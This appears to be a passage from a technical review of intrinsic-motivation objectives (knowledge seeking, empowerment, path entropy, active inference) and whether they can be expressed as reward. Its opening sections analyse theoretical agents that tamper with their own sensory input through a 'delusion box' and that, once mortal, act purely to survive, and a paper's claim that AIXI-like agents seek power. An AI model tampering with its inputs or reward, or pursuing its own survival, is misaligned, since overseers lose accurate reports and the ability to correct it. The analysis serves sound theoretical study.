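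They call this an argument, not a proof, and it covers only an idealised agent that already knows the true environment when it plans. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. The argument also assumes that there is no noise, which is an even more important premise. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau says that his early agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion, even though it involves no box.

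The Kullback-Leibler agent has a better defence. If the agent knows the program in the box, the reading it receives is a function of the world's reading. Processing data cannot add information about their source, so for any action in the world,

I(Θ; altered reading) ≤ I(Θ; original reading).

Leaving the box alone is therefore always at least as good as using it. The agent may still use the box for a time to learn how it works, or once it has nothing left to learn, since all actions are then equally good.

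The inequality does not prevent the agent from erasing what it has learned and learning it again. If the reward is the decrease in entropy, erasing 1 bit lowers the total reward by as much as relearning it raises it, so the agent gains nothing. If the reward is instead the divergence of the new weights from the old, the agent receives a positive reward each time the weights change, including when it forgets. The two definitions give the same average reward when the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, but forgetting violates that rule.

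### Exploration that destroys the agent

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. With a delusion box, the reward maximiser can get full reward as long as its program stays intact, so in their simplified case it behaves optimally by acting like an agent whose only goal is survival. A knowledge seeker also needs to survive, but it gains no information from survival alone. Ring and Orseau expect it to keep investigating the world, though somewhat more timidly.

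Caution can stop an agent from exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent for one step whenever the agent chooses a particular action. Once a survival agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses that action again, so it never learns whether the action has become harmless.

Orseau and colleagues show that the Kullback-Leibler agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trap ends the agent's learning, so the more the agent has left to learn, the stronger its reason to avoid one. Suppose the agent can safely learn ten facts, one per step and each worth 1 bit. There is also a red button that is equally likely to be fatal or harmless. Pressing the button first gives an expected gain of 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. Never pressing it gives 10 bits, and pressing it last gives 11.

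The agent therefore presses the button last. Discounting does not change this order. If the agent receives no reading when it dies, pressing the button yields only half a bit, but the agent still gains by pressing it. In this example, seeking information delays the fatal press but does not prevent it. An agent with endless safe facts to learn might never press the button.

Agents that seek reward face a similar danger if they must be asymptotically optimal in every environment. Suppose a safe action earns ½ per step, and an untested lever either earns 1 per step or destroys the agent. The agent can only learn which world it is in by pulling the lever. To guarantee that it approaches the best reward in both worlds, it must pull the lever, and in one of them it is destroyed. It still counts as optimal afterwards, because the definition compares its expected future reward with the best achievable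 from its current position, and a destroyed agent has no better option.

No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in all computable environments. A random policy has an advantage because it can explore infinitely often while the probability of exploring at any given step falls to 0. But repeated exploration adds to the risk. If each exploration carries a 1 per cent risk of death, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 of them.

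### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that AIXI is driven by empowerment as well as reward, and that this helps explain why such agents would seek power. Their argument starts from Self-AIXI, a 2023 version of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of planning through every possible future. It has four steps:

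1. Self-AIXI has a prediction ζ of its own actions, and learning brings ζ closer to the optimal policy π*. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence D(π* ‖ ζ).
2. Variational empowerment is the lower bound that uses an inverse model. It falls short of the mutual information by the divergence between the actions' true probabilities and the model's guesses.
3. They take π* as the true probabilities and ζ as the guesses, so that the penalty becomes the gap in the bound.
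4. As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence approaches 0. They conclude that it maximises variational empowerment.

The last step is wrong because a tighter bound doesn't imply more mutual information. When the divergence is zero, the bound equals the mutual information that the policy creates, which may be small. Under policy C, even a perfectly trained guesser gives a bound of 0 bits, because C's actions create no information.

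The third step is also wrong. Empowerment requires the probability of an action given what happens afterwards, but π* gives its probability given what happened before. For a single action, the formula for the mutual information therefore compares a probability with itself and gives 0, whatever the action does. For longer sequences, it measures how much the readings along the way influence later actions. This influence runs from the world to the agent, the reverse of empowerment, and Abel and colleagues call it plasticity.

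Hayashi and Takahashi describe the penalty as an established part of Self-AIXI, but also say that the original agent corresponds to a penalty weight of 0. The weight is positive in their main text and negative in parts of their appendix. The paper is purely theoretical.

They correctly describe how an empowerment maximiser would behave. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, it prefers the one with more possible actions. AIXI has this preference only if the extra options increase its expected reward. In the four-symbol example, with a reward of 1 for symbol 1, an AIXI that has learned how the world works chooses the dark room over the ring, even though it has no empowerment in the dark room.

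## Whether these objectives can be rewritten as reward

Expected reward and the information objectives are all policy functionals, since each gives every policy a number. An information objective such as predictive information can be rewritten as reward if some reward function ranks all policies in the same order. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward with language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, but a reward function has a meaning, which is the preference among behaviours that it produces. Two reward functions that produce the same preference therefore have the same meaning.

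### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If this held without restriction, every information objective could be rewritten as a reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions of the field. They stress that it holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, though they do not reject it.

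Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out those conditions. They describe a goal as a preference among probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions. The preference must satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
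- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some weighted coin toss between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

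The first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each history has a utility u, and that the value of a distribution over histories is its average utility. The reward for a step is the change in utility, u(history with the step) − u(history), and may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov, so it depends only on the latest observation and action. The discount may still vary from step to step.

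Abel and colleagues question two of the axioms, completeness and independence. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice cannot be compared has no complete ranking of outcomes. Independence excludes some attitudes to risk, including the choices between gambles that many people make in the Allais paradox. Information objectives satisfy completeness because they give every policy a number, but many of them violate independence.

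### Mixing two policies by a coin toss

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before the run and then follows policy π₁ or π₂ throughout. Half the runs come from each policy, so for any reward, even one that depends on the whole history,

J(mixture) = ½ J(π₁) + ½ J(π₂).

For any fixed reward, the expected reward of a mixture of two policies is a weighted average of their expected rewards, so it cannot be higher or lower than both. If an objective ranks the mixture above both policies, or below both, no fixed reward can reproduce that ranking.

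If the four-symbol example has a second dark room, where the sensor always shows 2, an agent that stays in either dark room has an occupancy entropy of 0 bits. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss has 1 bit, because over many runs the two symbols are equally frequent. This violates independence. Since the agent is indifferent between the rooms, it should also be indifferent between a toss that leads to the first room either way, which scores 0 bits, and a toss between the two rooms, which scores 1.

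Predictive information fails the test because a mixture of two policies can have less or more of it than either policy alone. Policy C, which circles clockwise, and its anticlockwise mirror image each have 2 bits of one-step mutual information. If a coin toss decides the direction, every reading has two equally likely successors, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. With windows of two readings, each policy alone still has 2 bits, but the mixture has 3. Two readings reveal both the cell and the direction, so there are eight equally likely windows, and each determines the next.

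| Objective | First policy | Second policy | Coin toss between them | Coin toss under any reward that matches the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy entropy, two dark rooms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One-step mutual information, two directions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-reading windows, two directions | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These values come from pooling many runs. In a single run, the agent sits in one room or circles in one direction, so its single-run scores are 0, 2 and 2 bits, which is consistent with a reward. Any score computed for each run separately and then averaged passes the test, because it is the expected utility of a history. Whether a reward can replace an information objective therefore depends on whether the information is computed from pooled runs or from single runs.

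Even without mixtures, Markov rewards cannot express every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves this and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward exists for a given task and construct it if so. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its counterexamples, a world with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. If the actions do not affect which state comes next, the rewards from the two states add up. The two acceptable policies together then earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be better than both of the others.

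The mutual information between state and action, the measure Belikov warns against, gives the same preference. If the two states are equally frequent, it is 1 bit for each acceptable policy and 0 for the others.

### Which objectives are already rewards

Some information objectives can be rewritten as reward because the score for a step does not depend on the agent's action probabilities. When the world channel is known, the entropy of the next state, H(W′ | w, a), is a fixed number for each state and action. The state part of the path entropy is therefore an ordinary reward, equal to 2 bits per step in the noise room. Visited empowerment is also an ordinary reward, since the capacity of a state does not depend on how the agent acts there.

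Information gain is a reward that depends on the agent's history. Given a fixed prior, Bayes' rule determines the weights of the hypotheses after any history, and so how much the last observation reduced their entropy. If the state includes these weights, information gain is a Markov reward.

The other objectives depend on the policy's own distribution:

| Objective | What determines the score for a step | Fixed reward? |
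|---|---|---|
| Next-state entropy | State and action | Yes, on states and actions |
| Visited empowerment | State | Yes, on states |
| Information gain | History and prior | Yes, on histories |
| Entropy or predictive information of a single run | History | Yes, on histories |
| Action entropy | The policy's probabilities in the current state | No |
| Created information | The policy's probabilities in the current state | No |
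| Pooled occupancy entropy | The policy's share of time in every state | No |
| Pooled predictive information | The frequencies of windows under the policy | No |

In the maximum occupancy principle, the term with weight v is a fixed reward, but the term with weight u is not.

A single decision is enough to show that action entropy can't be rewritten as reward. In the earlier example, where left earns 1 and right earns 0, the best policy with λ = 1 goes left two times in three. No reward for left and right makes that policy the only optimum, because a random choice earns a weighted average of the two actions' rewards, so always taking the better action does at least as well.

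Subramani and colleagues include this kind of objective in their comparison as regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy's action probabilities. They prove that it can capture some tasks that cannot be captured by reward machines, which extend Markov reward with a finite memory of past events. Reward machines can also capture some tasks that regularised reinforcement learning cannot.

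### A reward recomputed from the current policy

An agent can still use reward methods for an objective that is not a fixed reward. Write the objective as F(d), a function of the occupancy measure d. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, call this reinforcement learning with general utilities, and expected reward is the case in which F is linear. A small change of policy changes F by about

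Σ r(w, a) × (change in d(w, a)), with r(w, a) = ∂F/∂d(w, a).

The agent treats the slope r as a reward, improves its policy a little, and computes r again. When F is linear, the slope is the same everywhere and r is an ordinary reward. Otherwise it depends on the current policy. Apart from constants, which do not affect the policy, the slopes are:

| Objective | Recomputed reward |
|---|---|
| Occupancy entropy | −log₂ d(w) |
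| Action entropy | −log₂ π(w; a) |
| One-step predictive information | log₂ [p(s′ given s) / p(s′)] |

The agent earns most for states it rarely visits, for actions it rarely chooses, or for readings that the previous reading made much more likely. (For predictive information, the occupancy measure must record pairs of consecutive readings.)

The policy has to change in small steps. Suppose the agent chooses the first dark room in 70 per cent of runs and the second in 30 per cent, which gives an occupancy entropy of 0.88 bits. The recomputed reward is 0.51 in the first room and 1.74 in the second. A reward maximiser would therefore always choose the second room, and its entropy would drop to 0. The reward for the first room would then be infinite, so the agent would switch back. If the agent instead shifts its policy a fifth of the way towards always choosing the second room, the shares become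 56 and 44 per cent and the entropy rises to 0.99 bits.

At the optimum, the agent chooses each room half the time, and both rooms give a reward of 1 bit per step. A reward maximiser that received these final rewards would gain nothing by dividing its runs evenly, and could stay in one room forever. The reward guides the agent to the optimum only because the reward keeps changing.

#### Guarantees for concave objectives

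Action entropy and occupancy entropy are concave functions of the occupancy measure, meaning that a mixture of occupancy measures never scores less than the average of its parts. A decision problem with a concave objective is called a convex decision process. In such a process, if no small shift towards another achievable occupancy measure improves a policy's score, that policy is optimal.

Hazan and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 with occupancy entropy. Their method finds the best policy for the current reward, adds it with a small weight to a mixture of the earlier policies, and repeats. If the objective is smooth and concave and planning is exact, the mixture's shortfall from the optimum after k rounds is at most on the order of 1/k. Entropy is not smooth, because its slope is infinite at a state the agent never visits, so the method needs a slightly altered version of it.

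Milosevic and Scherf describe a second approach, by Zahavy and colleagues (2021), which turns the problem into a game between a player that chooses rewards and a player that chooses policies. For occupancy entropy the game follows from the identity

H(d) = min over q of Σ d(w) log₂ [1/q(w)].

In each round of the game, the reward player chooses a forecast q of where the agent will be, and the agent receives a reward of log₂ [1/q(w)] in state w, which is large when q(w) is small. The reward player tries to minimise this reward, so its best forecast is the agent's occupancy measure d. A player's regret is how much worse it does than it would have done with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. If both players' average regret approaches 0, the entropy of the agent's average occupancy measure approaches the maximum. The agent only maximises reward, although the reward changes every round.

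Neither guarantee covers predictive information. Mixing the two directions on the ring lowers one-step predictive information from 2 bits to 1, while mixing the two dark rooms raises it from 0 to 1, so it is neither concave nor convex. It can therefore have false peaks, which may partly explain why the combined controllers of Zahedi and colleagues got stuck at poor solutions.

#### Large worlds

Most earlier methods estimated the occupancy measure by counting visits to each state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Barakat and colleagues instead fit a probability model, such as a neural network, to the states that the current policy visits, and compute the reward from the model. Under their assumptions, the model's error grows with the number of parameters, not the number of states. They prove that the method approaches the best policy for concave objectives. For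 other objectives, they prove only that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero. Their experiments test the method on imitating demonstrations, not on maximising entropy.

An occupancy measure is also harder to learn than a value function. A state's value depends on where the agent can go from there, and standard algorithms learn it from the state's successors. They have no equally convenient rule for learning from predecessors, which occupancy requires because it depends on all the ways the agent can reach the state.

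Milosevic and Scherf argue that nonlinear objectives make little difference to deep reinforcement learning. The occupancy measure depends on a network's parameters in such a complicated way that even expected reward can have local maxima that are not global. Common actor-critic methods already handle this by taking small steps that stay close to the current policy, so they can use a recomputed reward as it is. Q-learning can't, because it looks for the best policy under a fixed reward, and in the dark rooms that policy had the lowest entropy of all.

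The demonstration used a five-by-five grid. Two policies had to differ as much as possible while the divergence between their mixture and a given policy stayed within 0.1 bits. The score was the mutual information between the policy's label and the state. The method came close to the best solution, but a result on one small grid is little evidence about large networks.

These methods are unnecessary when action entropy is the only nonlinear term. Action entropy depends on the policy only through the action probabilities in each state, so the Bellman equation of the maximum occupancy principle still applies, and simple iteration finds the best policy.

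### When the agent needs memory

Memory doesn't help an agent that observes the state to maximise pooled occupancy entropy, because a memoryless policy that randomises its actions can produce the same shares of time in each state as any policy with memory. Mutti and colleagues instead considered a limited number of runs. Barakat and colleagues describe the objective in that work as a function of the state frequencies observed in those runs.

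Memory can then matter a great deal. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a room on either side. It goes left or right from the hall, then returns, and each run has four readings. An agent that remembers its first choice can take the other door the second time, so its record is, say, hall, left, hall, right. The hall makes up half of the readings and each room a quarter, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. A memoryless agent does best to toss a fair coin in the hall. In half of its runs it visits the same room twice, which gives only 1 bit, so its average is 1.25 bits. If the readings are pooled over many runs, the entropy is 1.5 bits for both agents.

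The single-run entropy is a utility of the history, so its change at each step can serve as a reward. Reaching the left room for the first time raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit, and going back to the hall lowers it to 0.92. From there, entering the right room would add 0.58 bits, while entering the left room again would add only 0.08. The same step from the hall into the left room therefore gives a reward of 1 bit or 0.08 bits depending on the earlier visits, so no Markov reward defined on the three places can reproduce these values.

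Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case without any information measure. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. If its objective penalizes variance in the total strongly enough, it does best to choose the opposite of what it received, which requires memory. They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the missing part of the record to the state. For single-run entropy, the missing part is the number of visits to each state. After 100 readings, each one of four symbols, there are 176,851 possible tables of counts, so this solution soon requires a very large state space.

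### Utilities over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, drop the rewards from AIXI and let the agent maximise the expected value of any continuous utility over histories. A utility is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

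They point out that their framework includes the Square and Shannon knowledge-seeking agents. It also covers the single-run entropy of discounted symbol frequencies, since readings after step t can change those frequencies by at most γᵗ. The entropy of the long-run frequencies is not continuous, because no finite record constrains its value. Pooled occupancy entropy and pooled predictive information remain outside even this framework, because they fail the coin-toss test, which every expected utility passes.

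Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing readings, and a designer who gives AIXI a more general utility must decide how to treat them. If the stop is interpreted as the agent's death, the designer must assign a utility to every finite record. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 earns 1 and is safe, while action 2 earns 2 but half the time ends the run before the reward arrives. If the weight on rewards starts at ½ and halves at every step, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only ⅔.

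The other interpretation treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation gives zero reward. They can differ for a knowledge seeker. If its utility is the entropy it has removed from its weights, the worst continuation might be misleading readings that make it uncertain again.

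Assuming the worst has the practical advantage that if one program can approximate the utility from below, another can approximate the best achievable value from below. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

### Utility as the logarithm of a probability

A conversion in the other direction would express every reward as information. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start from a system with given probabilities and ask what reward each event should have. They impose three requirements:

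- The reward of an event is a real number.
- Rewards add up. The reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given that one has had the coffee.
- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

The only solution is r = k log P, with k positive. An event with probability 1 has reward 0, and every other event has a negative reward. Ortega and Braun define the utility of a sequence as its reward per step, so the expected utility of a process is minus its entropy rate. With k = 1 and logarithms to base 2, policies D and C score 0 per reading, R scores −1 and N scores −2.

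The maximum occupancy principle rests on almost the same argument but gives the logarithm the opposite sign, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues assume that improbable steps earn more reward. Additivity therefore explains why the logarithm appears in both theories, but whether an agent should seek or avoid surprise is an assumption in each.

Ortega and Braun also show how to convert rewards that a designer has already chosen. An outcome x with desirability v(x) gets a probability proportional to 2^(αv(x)), where α is any positive number (they use base e instead of 2). In the four-symbol example, the external reward is 1 for symbol 1 and 0 for the others. With α = 1, the probabilities are 2/5 for symbol 1 and 1/5 for each of the others, so the new rewards are −1.32 and −2.32 bits. Policy D now earns −1.32 per step, and N, C and R earn −2.07 on average, so the gap is still 0.75. The conversion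 has only subtracted a constant from every reward, so in Abel and Ho's terms the two rewards have the same meaning.

This works because the probabilities stay fixed while the agent chooses its policy. They describe what the designer wants to happen, and their logarithm is an ordinary reward. If they instead describe the agent's actual behaviour, the reward changes with the policy. Whatever the agent usually does is then desirable by definition, and the agent maximises expected utility by becoming as predictable as possible.

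Ortega and Braun allow the agent's distribution P over sequences of actions and observations to differ from the actual distribution, in which the world supplies the probabilities of the observations. The agent's expected reward is then minus the sum of the actual distribution's entropy and its divergence from P. In one simulation, the agent predicted a coin that landed heads nine times in ten. The divergence fell towards 0 as the agent learned the coin's bias, leaving a loss of about 0.47 bits per toss, the entropy of the coin. An agent that could replace the coin with a two-headed one would remove this loss too, so an agent with this objective would be drawn to darkness, as would one rewarded for predictable readings.

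### What an optimal policy reveals about its world

Information also appears when an agent pursues nothing but reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about a world from being told the best policy in it. The world has n states and m actions. The observer knows the reward, which depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere, but considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The answer is exactly n log m bits, whatever the reward and whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a finite sum or a long-run average. (A sum over a single step needs a further condition on the starting state.)

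The proof has three steps:

1. A deterministic, memoryless policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies.
2. Two policies earn exactly the same only in a set of worlds with total probability 0. Almost every world therefore has a single best policy.
3. Every policy is equally likely to be the best. If a policy that goes left in some state is best in one world, then swapping the effects of left and right in that state gives an equally likely world in which going right is best.

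Learning which of mⁿ equally likely policies is best provides log mⁿ = n log m bits. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, so learning which is best provides about 6.3 bits.

This is also the most that such a policy could reveal, since a table with n entries and m options per entry holds no more. The number does not measure skill, because a policy that earns the lowest possible reward is the best policy for the reversed reward and so reveals just as much. The result also does not show that the agent contains a model of its world, since a designer who knows the world could work out the policy and install it as a plain table. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent stores the information.

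The result depends heavily on the observer's initial ignorance. It extends to any prior that stays the same when the actions in a state swap labels, but not to an observer who already knows what some of the actions do. The ring in the four-symbol example, whose transitions are all certain, is among the worlds with total probability 0. It has ties, since with a reward for symbol 1, an agent in cell 3 can do equally well going either way round. Harwood and colleagues leave random policies, policies with memory and nearly optimal policies to later work.

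Unlike a Kullback-Leibler agent, the agent in this result is not rewarded for information. The n log m bits are a by-product of its success at collecting reward, and they are available to anyone who knows its policy and goal.

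## Whether information can replace reward as the account of what agents pursue

In their review of intrinsic motivation, Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat external reward as the by-product. They hold that animals and agents pursue the entropy of their future paths, and that food, water and other external rewards matter only because they keep those paths open. The argument has four premises:

1. Animals and people do many things that bring no external reward.
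2. An agent that maximised reward would end up repeating a few fixed patterns, which healthy animals rarely do.
3. A single objective must stand above all the changing goals. Otherwise each goal would need another goal to explain it, without end.
4. Path entropy can be that objective, because in a body that can die it produces food-seeking and caution as well as variety.

In this scheme the objective never changes, but drives and goals are temporary. When a roaming animal runs short of water, it becomes thirsty, and thirst gives it a goal, such as walking to one of two wells. After it drinks, the thirst and the goal disappear and the animal goes on roaming.

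### Behaviour that brings no reward

Newborns move their limbs without a clear aim. Children choose harder games when they play for fun than when they try to win. Adults keep exploring when returns fall and costs rise, and zebrafish keep swimming although every place is about equally rewarding. Mice explore a maze when they could stay in a cage with free food. The citations need care, because Moreno-Bote and colleagues write of rats but cite a study of mice, and they cite a paper on patience in foraging for the claim that monkeys give up reward to get information.

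These examples show that animals act even when no food or drink is immediately at stake, but they don't rule out reward as the explanation. As conceded in the review, a reward maximiser looks ahead and may explore now to collect more later. The value of food also falls as an animal fills up, so a well-fed mouse gives up little by exploring.

The second premise rests on the example of a dishwashing robot. Its designer has to weigh a clean glass against a heavy pot, saved energy or less noise, and the weights are arbitrary. Once the robot has learned its task, it always does the same thing in the same state. If its owner moves it to a student canteen without delicate glasses, the reward no longer fits the job.

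A fixed rule can produce varied behaviour. An animal that always attends to its most urgent need alternates between eating, drinking and resting, in an order that changes with the weather and the food supply. But a fixed reward does not easily explain why an animal acts differently in exactly the same state. Maximising path entropy is one possible reason. Another is that prey benefit from being unpredictable when a predator can learn their habits.

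The regress of goals is no argument for information in particular. A single reward function would end it just as well.

### Which objective the data favour

The most specific evidence comes from monkeys that work to find out in advance what reward is coming, although the knowledge cannot change the outcome. Dopamine neurons in their midbrain respond to an informative cue as they do to a drop of juice. Path entropy does not explain this well, because a cue that cannot change what happens next opens up no new actions, so an agent that maximises action entropy has no reason to work for it. Information gain fits better. Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that monkeys weigh the value of information against the reward they give up for it. This suggests that monkeys value information and reward on a common scale, but not that they seek juice as a means to information or variety.

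In mice exploring an open arena without reward, bursts of dopamine coincide at random with ordinary movements such as rearing or running. A movement that coincides with a burst becomes more likely to recur, and the movements after it become more varied. The review suggests that the dopamine may encode −log π(w; a), a reward for improbable actions. In that case rare movements should come with larger bursts than common ones, a pattern that would not appear if bursts fell on movements at random.

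The review cites Brändle and colleagues (2023), who report that empowerment contributes to people's exploration in a creative video game. It also cites Rens and colleagues (2023) for evidence that people maximise entropy when they choose freely, and Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) for novelty as a drive of exploration. Each study supports a different quantity. An agent that seeks action entropy presses buttons that do nothing, while one that seeks empowerment ignores them, so the findings cannot all support the same precise objective. Empowerment could also contribute to exploration alongside a separate desire for reward.

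Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose distinguishing the theories by extreme cases where each seems to fail. A reward maximiser would starve between equally attractive hay and water, like Buridan's donkey. An agent that seeks information gain would stare at a noisy television if it did not know there was nothing to learn. An agent that maximises path entropy would never leave a roulette table with a huge number of possible bets.

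The first two cases are weak. A donkey that starves collects less reward than one that picks a side at random, and the information an agent can gain from noise shrinks as it learns how often each outcome occurs. The roulette table is a better test. Choosing among 37 numbers yields up to 5.2 bits per spin, but most people still go home. A defender could answer that life outside the casino offers even more paths, but would have to count those paths to support the claim.

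### What the modeller supplies

Path entropy also leaves some choices open, and the review uses them to recover rival theories as special cases. With the weight on action entropy fixed at u = 1, a negative weight v on state entropy is supposed to approximate empowerment, and a large v is supposed to approximate information gain if the agent's beliefs are its state. Both approximations can be very inaccurate.

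With v = −1 the score for a step is H(A | w) − H(W′ | w, a). In the four-symbol example, an agent that picks its three actions at random scores as follows, in bits:

| Place | Approximation | Information the actions create |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.58 | 0 |
| Noise room | −0.42 | 0 |
| Ring | 1.58 | 1.58 |

An agent that maximizes the approximation avoids noise, but the approximation cannot distinguish useful actions from useless ones. It also undermines the argument for survival. At γ = 0.9, staying in the noise room forever is worth −4.2 bits and death is worth 0, so an agent that could not leave the room would maximize its score by dying.

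Suppose an agent approximates information gain by the entropy over its possible next beliefs. Two hypotheses are equally likely, and a poor sensor identifies the true one six times in ten. One reading leaves the agent 60 per cent confident in one of the hypotheses, and it is equally likely to be either. The entropy over its next belief is therefore 1 bit, but the agent has learned only 0.03 bits about which hypothesis is true. Even when it is almost certain, each further reading moves its belief slightly up or down, which adds about 0.97 bits to the approximation. A perfect sensor gives 1 bit on the first reading and nothing afterwards, so an agent maximising the approximation would prefer the poor sensor.

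The review avoids mutual information because the information shared by whole paths of actions and states is not the sum of the information shared by their parts, so it has no Bellman equation. This is true of whole paths, but Leibfried and colleagues showed that a discounted sum of one-step mutual informations does have one.

#### Particular preferences

Path entropy predicts how much an agent values food in general, once the modeller has specified what keeps the agent alive, but it predicts no preference between two foods that nourish equally well. It also does not explain why a parent would risk its life for its young, since the parent's own paths end if it dies.

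Proponents can attribute such preferences to drives. According to the review, thirst warns of dehydration, and pain and fatigue stop the jerky, joint-damaging movements that an entropy objective would otherwise encourage. This is biologically plausible, but the same explanation works if the objective is survival instead of entropy.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with a basic drive to keep themselves intact. They seek empowerment because an agent with more control over its future has more ways to avoid death. The paper argues that this can extend to empowering others, whose help keeps more futures open to the agent. It outlines a framework for studying these ideas and reports no experiments.

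Whether an agent fundamentally pursues survival or open paths, it eats, avoids cliffs and keeps escape routes open. The two accounts predict different behavior when safety requires giving up choice. In the earlier example, an agent always has one harmless action and one fatal one. At γ = 0.9, the entropy agent takes the fatal action one time in six. A more patient agent is more careful, but at γ = 0.99 it still takes the fatal action about one time in thirty. An agent that pursues only survival never takes it. Most animals would presumably stick to the safe action, which would count against path entropy as an account of what they pursue.

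#### What counts as death

Fatal states matter so much in this account that a critic may suspect they are really negative rewards. Moreno-Bote and colleagues reply that an infinite penalty for death would produce a deterministic policy that stays as far from danger as possible, whereas their agent varies its behaviour and rules out only the fatal moves.

The reply overstates the contrast. If death has a reward of minus infinity and everything else a reward of 0, all policies with no risk of death are equally good, including one that picks among the safe actions at random. Adding action entropy to the reward would select that one. The entropy agent gives every available action some probability, so it rules out fatal actions only if the modeller removes them from the list. The variety in behaviour comes from the entropy term, whichever way the modeller represents death.

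*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* raises the more basic objection that an agent maximising the entropy of everything should find death attractive. When an organism dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down, and physically this is a state of high entropy. Death has zero entropy in the model only because the modeller stops counting when the agent can no longer act.

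With v = 0, as in most of the experiments, the objection has little force, since a dead body takes no actions. But with a positive v, the agent should prefer to die if its remains count as part of its state and produce 3 bits per step while its life produces 2. So path entropy needs a prior division between agent and environment, and the survival argument depends on that division. The paper calls this an implicit constraint of "model evidence", a term from active inference, but that name is an interpretation and doesn't follow from the argument.

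### Agents that seek expected sensations

Active inference gives surprise the opposite sign. It grew out of the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which organisms persist by staying within the states they expect, such as a normal body temperature. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent by two models, one of what it predicts will happen after each course of action and one of what it prefers to happen. The agent favours courses of action with low expected free energy.

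For a single future reading S and a hidden world state W, with preferences over readings, the expected free energy is

G = D(predicted readings ‖ preferred readings) + H(S | W).

Da Costa and colleagues call the divergence "risk", although they apply the same idea to external states. Risk is low when the agent expects to see things in the proportions it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about the reading if it knew the state. A person who has lost their keys at night and looks under the street lamp first is avoiding ambiguity.

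The same number splits in another way:

G = −E[ log₂ p(S) ] − I(W; S),

where p is the preferred distribution. The first term is the mean surprise of the readings relative to the preferences. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected reward with log₂ p(S) as the reward. The second term is the information that the reading gives about the hidden state, so the agent also has a reason to explore.

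Suppose an agent in the four-symbol example prefers symbol 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. It is about to enter one of the three places and take one reading. The hidden state is the room or, on the ring, the cell. In bits:

| Place | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Mean surprise | Information about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
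| Noise room | 0.62 | 2 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 2 |

The agent narrowly prefers the dark room. If its preference for symbol 1 were below about 68 per cent, it would choose the ring.

#### The dark-room objection

Critics object that an agent which avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Proponents of active inference reply that in an ordinary dark room the agent would become more and more surprised as it got hungry, because its body prefers to be fed, watered and warm. Moreno-Bote and colleagues counter this reply by supposing that the room has food, water and shelter.

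The next defence is the information term, which gives the agent a reason to leave a stocked room and explore the rest of the world, but only while there is something to learn. On the ring, the first reading reveals the agent's cell. After that, the agent knows what it will observe after each action, so the information term is 0, and an agent with the preferences above walks to cell 1 and stays there.

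Preferring all four symbols equally doesn't help for long either. Before the first reading, the ring scores 0 and both rooms score 2. After it, every action on the ring leads to a known symbol and so has a risk of 2 bits, the same as sitting in the dark.

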